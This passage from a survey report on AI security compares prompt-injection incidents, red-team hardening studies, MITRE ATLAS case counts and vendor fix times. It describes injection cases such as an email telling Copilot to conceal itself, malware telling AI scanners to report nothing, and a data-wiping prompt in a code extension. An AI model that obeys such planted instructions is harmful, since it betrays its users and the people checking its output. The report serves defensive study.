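The larger set produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but only the first difference is large, and two of the others are one task each. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already succeeded on the untrained Qwen model. The table compares two trained agents, so it doesn't suggest that training on attacks is worse than no training.

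He and colleagues think the attack tools got stuck on tricks that worked. After finding one, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, a tool earns rewards by rewording it. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

The researchers' system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for finding a new technique. Attacks on agents trained with it succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks, even when attackers could revise their text about 250 times. The hardened Qwen model also completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% for the original. The older methods often made agents less useful, and in the worst case the Llama model's completion rate fell from 40% to 15%. The number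 of attacks in a company's training set is therefore a poor guide to how safe its agent is.

### Confirmed attacks and demonstrations

Most of what the public knows about hijacked agents comes from researchers attacking their own accounts. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. The Next Web reported that Miggo Security hijacked Google's Gemini with calendar invitations in January 2026, also as a demonstration. Rehberger built a virus, AgentHopper, that could spread between programmers through the agents that read their code. He limited it to demonstration projects and made it ask for approval before spreading.

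In July 2025 a hacker targeted the public through Amazon Q's extension for a popular code editor. On July 13 the hacker added to the extension's code a prompt that told the agent to wipe data, and Amazon released it to users on July 17, according to *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025). AWS (2025) confirmed that it had distributed the malicious code but said a syntax error had stopped it from running. Johnivan reports that the hacker wanted to warn users about Amazon's security.

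It's debatable whether this was prompt injection. The hacker got in with an access token, and the prompt arrived as part of the product rather than in text the agent was reading for a user.

A case from December 2026 fits the definition better. A developer in China found that Alibaba Cloud's servers were answering some of his agent's routine requests with instructions to send back his login name, internet address and the agent's own instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company confirmed this, described it as a measure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop using prompts for that purpose. No agent is known to have complied.

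The companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found the previous winter also used injections on people who hadn't agreed to them. In both of these cases the senders were businesses with a commercial or security motive. If any attempt on the public counts, the first known malicious use of an injection against an agent came no later than July 2025, about three years after Preamble's report. None of the three cases led to a documented theft or loss, so they don't show when such an attack first succeeded and caused damage.

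Successful thefts could easily have gone unnoticed. The EchoLeak email included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email, and the victim would have seen at most a broken image. The small number of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that criminals aren't using the attack.

### Can anyone cure it?

According to the newsletter Vibesec, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that prompt injection differs from SQL injection and might not have a systematic fix. The reason, which Willison had given in 2023, is that a language model has no reliable internal boundary between instructions and data. The NCSC therefore advised organizations to reduce the risk and limit the damage rather than wait for a complete fix.

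Others expect better design to contain the problem. Gruss compared today's agents to the software of the 1990s, whose design flaws took engineers decades to bring under control. He thought agents needed either controls added case by case or a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, in the models or in the software around them. Rehberger, who also puts little trust in the model, advised Cognition to get the user's approval through a channel outside the chat and to block outgoing connections by default.

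These positions are closer than they sound. CaMeL assumes that an injection can fool the model that reads untrusted text, and it limits what can happen next. This approach could work well for an agent with a narrow job, such as copying invoice totals into a spreadsheet, because its developer can list every action it should take. A general assistant is much harder to protect because people want it to read messages from strangers, use their private files and send replies, which are all three parts of Willison's trifecta.

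Containment also depends on ordinary software, which has its own flaws. EchoLeak sent data out through a Microsoft service on the approved list, and Claude Code leaked data through commands that Anthropic had considered harmless. The flaw in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, reported in November 2026, allowed leaks that the setting was meant to restrict. Vendors could patch all three without solving prompt injection, which is the best practical argument for containment. But each patch closed only one route, so attackers could still use any other route that remained open.

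## Academic labs, company teams and independent hackers compared

Security firms and lone researchers found most of the known flaws in AI agents, while university groups published most of the early work on data poisoning, membership inference and adversarial examples. This suggests that academics discover kinds of attack, hackers find flaws in particular products, and company teams fix them. Counting papers, counting incidents and comparing the dates of the four attacks are three ways to test this, but each is biased toward some finders.

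### Who writes the papers

Hagendorff and Meding (2020) compared universities and companies across machine learning as a whole in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*. They collected 10,807 papers published at three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019, sorted them by the employers the authors had listed, and put papers with both kinds of employer in a mixed group.

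To find out who took up new topics first, researchers searched conference papers for "adversarial" and "reinforcement" (as in reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards), two words they treated as covering three fashionable topics. At two of the conferences, academic papers trailed industry papers by about two years. Industry papers also received more citations, and the gap was widest for papers from 2015.

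The two-year figure is poor evidence about attacks. The word "adversarial" also appears in "generative adversarial network", an unrelated technique, extremely popular at the time, in which one network makes fake images and a second learns to spot them. The search also covered reference lists, so a paper on medical scans would count if it merely cited a paper on that technique. Even a perfect search would measure how quickly each group adopted a topic, not who discovered it.

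The citation gap is also hard to interpret. Hagendorff and Meding point out that companies hire successful academics, who might have written highly cited papers wherever they worked. The size of the gap also depends on where the mixed papers go. Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos (2021), in *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision*, collected 14,686 papers from five vision conferences between 2010 and 2019. Their totals give these averages:

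| Authors' employers | Papers | Share of papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 10,739 | 73% | 10.1 |
| Academic and company | 3,399 | 23% | 11.7 |
| Company only | 548 | 4% | 23.5 |

Company-only papers average 2.3 times as many citations as academic papers. Counting every paper with a company author as company work lowers the company average to 13.3, only 1.3 times the academic average. The company-only group is also small enough that a few famous papers could raise its average considerably.

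Mixed papers rose from 15% of the total in 2010 to 37% in 2019, by which time a simple split between academics and companies no longer described a large part of vision research. Mixed papers were less common at two general AI conferences, where Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, identified 1,919 joint papers among 20,549 between 2010 and 2023, or about 9%.

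None of these three studies counts papers on attacks separately. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how many there are. The researchers ran a simple classifier over 612,495 papers posted online in the previous ten years, and it picked out just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples. A language model then narrowed these to 1,652 that might propose defenses. The researchers didn't sort the papers by employer, and they deliberately tolerated many false matches.

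These papers are spread very unevenly across subjects. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) found only 53 papers that attacked models trained on tables of data, such as bank records or patients' test results. Its search was much stricter, so the two totals aren't directly comparable, but the difference is still enormous. The 88 security papers that Apruzzese and colleagues read were also skewed toward images. A count of papers therefore gives a lot of weight to problems that are convenient to study and almost none to flaws that hackers describe in blog posts.

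### Who appears in the incident records

Incident databases have roughly the opposite bias. MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public collection of methods for attacking AI systems. The July 2026 release (MITRE ATLAS, 2026) includes 68 case studies, divided into exercises (demonstrations) and incidents.

The following count uses that division and classifies each of the 50 demonstrations by the people named as its actors. A demonstration counts as academic if any of them worked at a university, and as a company team's if they attacked their own employer's product. The rest count as independent, including attacks by large security companies on someone else's product. The one test MITRE ran itself has a separate row.

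| Finder | 2019–2022 | 2023–2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: outside companies | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| Independent: lone researchers | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Academic, wholly or partly | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Company team | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| MITRE | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 38 | 50 |

Independent finders account for 72% of the demonstrations, but lone researchers account for only 20%, and half of the lone researchers' cases come from one person, Johann Rehberger. Academics lead company teams by seven cases to six, but three of the academic cases also had company authors. If those three count as company work, company teams lead by nine to four. The order of these two groups therefore depends on how joint work is coded, but independent finders come first either way.

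Independent finders made 3 of the first 12 demonstrations and 33 of the next 38. One reason for the increase is that hackers started attacking chatbots and agents, which anyone can do from home. About half of all the demonstrations involve prompt injection.

The other reason is how cases get into the database. Four of the six company-team cases entered it within two months of its creation in October 2020, when it had few other contributors. The collection then grew slowly to 33 cases by September 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), and more than doubled in the following ten months. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense thanked 16 organizations for helping with this expansion, all of them companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks.

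Security firms also submit their own findings, which is good publicity. Trend Micro announced that it had submitted its "latest discovery" to ATLAS and noted that MITRE had accepted only 31 cases since 2020. The firm had found thousands of poorly protected online software repositories, some containing AI models that an intruder could have changed. It described the case as based on "a real-world data poisoning attack", but ATLAS classifies it as an exercise.

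News coverage probably matters too. On February 6, 2026, MITRE added four cases about OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that was attracting a lot of attention. The oldest was 12 days old, but the study of poisoned image lists entered the database two years after it was first published.

### What the real attackers did

In one of the 18 incidents, a security firm discovered that the face-recognition company Clearview AI had left its code exposed. The other 17 were hostile, though some, such as the corruption of Tay by Twitter users, could hardly be called criminal.

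| Main method | Hostile incidents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 4 |
| Data poisoning | 2 |
| Prompt injection | 2 |
| Jailbreaking or copying a model | 2 |
| Stolen passwords, malicious software or ordinary flaws | 5 |
| Using an AI service to run ordinary malware | 2 |

The largest losses came from people who evaded models without calculating gradients. Two people in China bought face photos, turned them into videos and fed these to a tax office's face-recognition check through a fake phone camera. They issued fraudulent invoices worth $77 million. In California, a man put photos of himself in wigs on forged driver's licenses, wore the same wigs for the matching selfies, and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits.

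Other attackers were less successful. In June 2025 the security company Check Point reported malware containing a message that told AI scanners to say they had found nothing. None of the models Check Point tried followed the instruction. The malware predates the hacked Amazon Q extension of July 2025, which makes it the earliest known hostile use of prompt injection.

According to the database, no university reported any of the hostile incidents. Affected companies reported six, other companies' security teams reported ten, and Ukraine's computer emergency team reported one. Universities don't run the products and rarely see their logs, so the public learns of a real attack mainly when a company decides to publish it.

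Membership inference doesn't appear among the 68 cases. An attacker who uses it only asks a model ordinary questions, so the model's owner would have little reason to notice, and the person whose record was exposed would be even less likely to know. Its absence is therefore better evidence that the attack leaves few traces than that people rarely use it.

### The four attacks side by side

The next table lists the main dates. Membership inference has two rows because attacks on genetic databases came eight years before attacks on machine-learning models. The product dates are upper limits, since earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed.

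| Attack | First known finder | First publication | First product affected | First instance fix | First class mitigation | Class lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Academics at Dalhousie University, then Berkeley | 2004; practical attack in 2008 | Tay, March 2016 | None with a date; Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day | Precautions for Gmail's spam filter, described in 2018 | At most about 10 years from 2008, if Google was using them |
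| Membership inference, genetic statistics | Academics in Phoenix and Los Angeles | August 29, 2008 | NIH databases, 2008 | August 25, 2008 | The same withdrawal of data | Minus 4 days |
| Adversarial examples | Academics, in two groups | September and December 2013 | Tesla Autopilot, March 2019 | Cylance, July 2019 | Scrambled inputs in Gmail, by October 2025 | At most 12 years and 1 month; still open on a strict reading |
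| Membership inference, models | Academics at Cornell Tech and INRIA | October 2016 | Google's and Amazon's training services, October 2016 | None known | Private training for Gboard, by February 2022 | At most 5 years and 4 months |
| Prompt injection | Preamble, a startup | September 5, 2022 | GPT-3, May 2022 | MathGPT, some time after January 2023 | Ranked instructions in GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | At most 1 year and 10 months; still open on a strict reading |

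MathGPT was a small public application that used GPT-3 to turn math questions into code, which it then ran. In January 2023 a researcher used prompt injection to obtain its secret access key. Its developers replaced the key and began filtering some prompts, but MITRE ATLAS gives no date for these fixes.

The dates ATLAS gives for whole cases are unsuitable for this table. ATLAS dates the Cylance bypass to September 7, 2019, seven weeks after the blog post it cites, and the poisoned image lists to June 2024, though the researchers first described them in February 2023. Using the June 2024 date would make the wait for checksums negative.

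### Do academics find general attacks first?

Academics were the first to publish work on data poisoning, membership inference and adversarial examples. They described these attacks in general terms, which let others apply them to new systems. The Berkeley group's classification of attacks, for example, suggested kinds of poisoning that spammers hadn't tried.

Prompt injection is the clear exception, because the idea came from Preamble. This first publication would also count as academic if the classification rule were applied mechanically, since one of the September 2022 paper's eight authors worked at a university.

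Spam filters are a second exception if we count evasion in general. Spammers and programmers worked on the problem before university researchers supplied the theory.

Academics' lead may also come partly from how people assign credit. Researchers are paid to publish and name what they find, whereas a spammer keeps a working trick secret and a company can fix a flaw without telling anyone. An attack often gets its name from the first widely read account rather than from its discoverer, as happened with prompt injection. Later papers cite that account, which makes the discoverer harder to find.

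Prompt injection was different, apparently because anyone with an account could find it by typing ordinary sentences. If so, academics will probably keep their lead on attacks that need mathematics or expensive experiments, such as poisoning a language model during pretraining, and lose it where anyone can experiment on a finished product.

### Do hackers get quicker fixes?

The ATLAS count fits well with the first half of the claim about hackers, that they find most flaws in products. But the database favors hackers, because it collects attacks on named systems and takes submissions from security firms. Academics find such flaws too. Researchers at three universities in China and Australia found 20 flaws, each of which could let an attacker run code, in 11 toolkits for building language-model applications.

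For the second half, 13 reports by outsiders about AI assistants and agents have usable dates. They come from Rehberger, Tenable, Varonis, Aim Security, HiddenLayer and a Microsoft team. The Microsoft team told Anthropic on April 29, 2026, that text posted on GitHub could make a version of Claude Code reveal a secret key, and Anthropic blocked the attack six days later.

| Outcome | Reports | Wait |
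|---|---|---|
| Fixed within three months | 6 | 1, 6, 11, 12, 44 and at most 87 days |
| Fixed later | 3 | Between 90 and 260 days |
| No fix known at the last record | 4 | From at least 77 days to at least 21 months |

The median for the nine fixed cases is 44 days. Including the four open cases raises it to between 77 and 150 days. In the Zero Day Initiative's sample of ordinary software, the yearly medians for fixed cases were 96 to 119 days. Among flaws that get fixed, vendors may therefore be fixing those in AI products faster, perhaps because many of these products run on the vendor's own servers. But people tend to blog about dramatic flaws, so these 13 reports are unlikely to be typical.

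It is harder to tell whether hackers get quicker fixes than academics, because the two groups usually report different things. A hacker typically asks a vendor to close one hole. The researchers who studied image lists asked the maintainers of ten datasets to change how they publish data, and six did so within 15 months. When academics reported individual flaws in 63 email agents, the flaws were still open when they published. Yet the NIH closed its databases within two months of a warning from academics. These cases don't show that either group gets quicker fixes.

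The vendor seems to matter more. In March 2025 Pillar Security reported the same trick, instructions hidden in invisible characters, to the makers of two coding assistants. GitHub added a warning about hidden text, while Cursor said the risk was the user's responsibility. Lumia Security showed how to steal login tokens from the desktop applications of three AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the report as informational, and Microsoft said the attack didn't cross a security boundary. Reports that vendors reject never get a repair date, so average repair times leave them out. The averages also omit flaws at vendors with no channel for reports, and 36% of the vendors Piao and colleagues studied had none.

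### Do company teams deploy fastest and publish least?

Company teams have an advantage because they can change the product themselves. OpenAI published its method for ranking instructions in April 2024 and three months later released a model trained with it. Google's researchers had a new defense running in Gmail by the time they described the attack.

Other company defenses took much longer. Google researchers published a practical method for private training in July 2016, and the company announced its use of a related method in the Gboard keyboard five years and seven months later. CaMeL, which Google researchers helped design, was a research prototype when they published it in March 2025. Ranking instructions changes how a model is trained but not how people use it, whereas private training makes a model less capable and CaMeL requires someone to write security rules. The drawbacks of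 each defense explain these differences in timing better than who invented it.

Publications probably overrepresent companies' quick successes, because a company can safely write about a flaw it repaired before anyone noticed, but describing one it can't repair would help attackers. Testing the claim properly would require a company's internal records, including the findings that its engineers postponed or rejected.

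The evidence that company teams publish little is much stronger. Microsoft's red team did not date any of the five cases in its main paper. Only one of the six company-team cases in ATLAS is from after 2021. In that case, published in May 2026, Microsoft's researchers found that a single prompt injection could let an attacker run code through Semantic Kernel, the company's free toolkit for building agents.

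The team behind that case also attacked Claude Code, so it counts once as a company team and once as an independent finder. Its two reports are equally detailed, which suggests that company teams' silence has less to do with the testers than with what their employers gain or lose by publishing.

### Are the delays getting shorter?

The class lags in the table seem to have shrunk, with two exceptions. They fall from about ten years or more for poisoning and adversarial examples to less than two for prompt injection. But the NIH acted on the genetic databases before the paper appeared in 2008, and spam filters were already being retrained when researchers measured good-word attacks on them.

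Recent attacks have had less time to build up a long lag, so it is fairer to compare the defenses that existed when each attack was the same age. By December 2026, when prompt injection was four years and three months old, vendors had put at least four kinds of defense against it into products. At that age, adversarial examples had no known defense in a product. For membership inference against models, there was a free testing tool, but no known product used a neural network with private training. The one defense against the practical poisoning attack of 2008 had been tested only in a laboratory.

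By this measure, companies responded sooner to prompt injection than to adversarial examples. But these defenses are all partial, and the size of the difference depends on the starting date used. Prompt injection worked on a product from the day Preamble found it, whereas adversarial examples were mainly confined to laboratories for more than five years, so companies had little to fix during that time.

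The gap narrows if the lag is measured from the first affected product, but prompt injection still has the shorter lag. Gmail had its new defense at most about six and a half years after the Tesla demonstration, while OpenAI released GPT-4o mini two years and two months after Preamble's report. On a strict reading, neither attack has a class mitigation yet, so there are no completed lags to compare.

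The record for individual flaws shows no clear improvement either. The Zero Day Initiative's medians barely changed between 2016 and 2026, and nearly all the dated reports about AI products come from 2024 to 2026, which is too short a period to establish a trend. At most, these dates suggest that companies now start working on partial defenses earlier, probably because the attacks reach their customers earlier.

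### AI systems as finders

AI systems could become a fourth source of findings. In March 2025, Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could break defenses against adversarial examples, a task that researchers regularly write papers about. They gave the agents a defense's code and the paper describing it, and asked for altered images that would fool the defense.

The benchmark had 24 defenses that a teacher had rewritten as clear exercises and 51 implementations of defenses in researchers' own, often messy, code. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the defenses in researchers' code. The agent that did best on the researchers' code broke 21% of those defenses and 54% of the exercises. Giving the agents a published attack on the same defense didn't help much, which suggests that the difficulty was in making the attack work rather than in thinking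 of it.

Those results are now mainly of historical interest because models have since become far more capable. By 2026, both Pwn2Own contestants and company red teams were using AI systems to search for flaws.

These systems are productive, but it is less clear how original they are. The attack tools in the PIPETTE study found thousands of successful prompt injections but tended to reword tricks that had already worked. None of the four attacks in the table began with an AI system, though all four predate today's agents.

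Such a discovery would also be hard to identify in the existing records. ATLAS lists a person, group or organization behind every demonstration but has no separate field for the tools they used. The rule used for the other sources credits an agent's finding to whoever was running the agent. A lone researcher with a hundred agents would therefore count as an independent hacker, and a company's automated red team as a company team that publishes very little.
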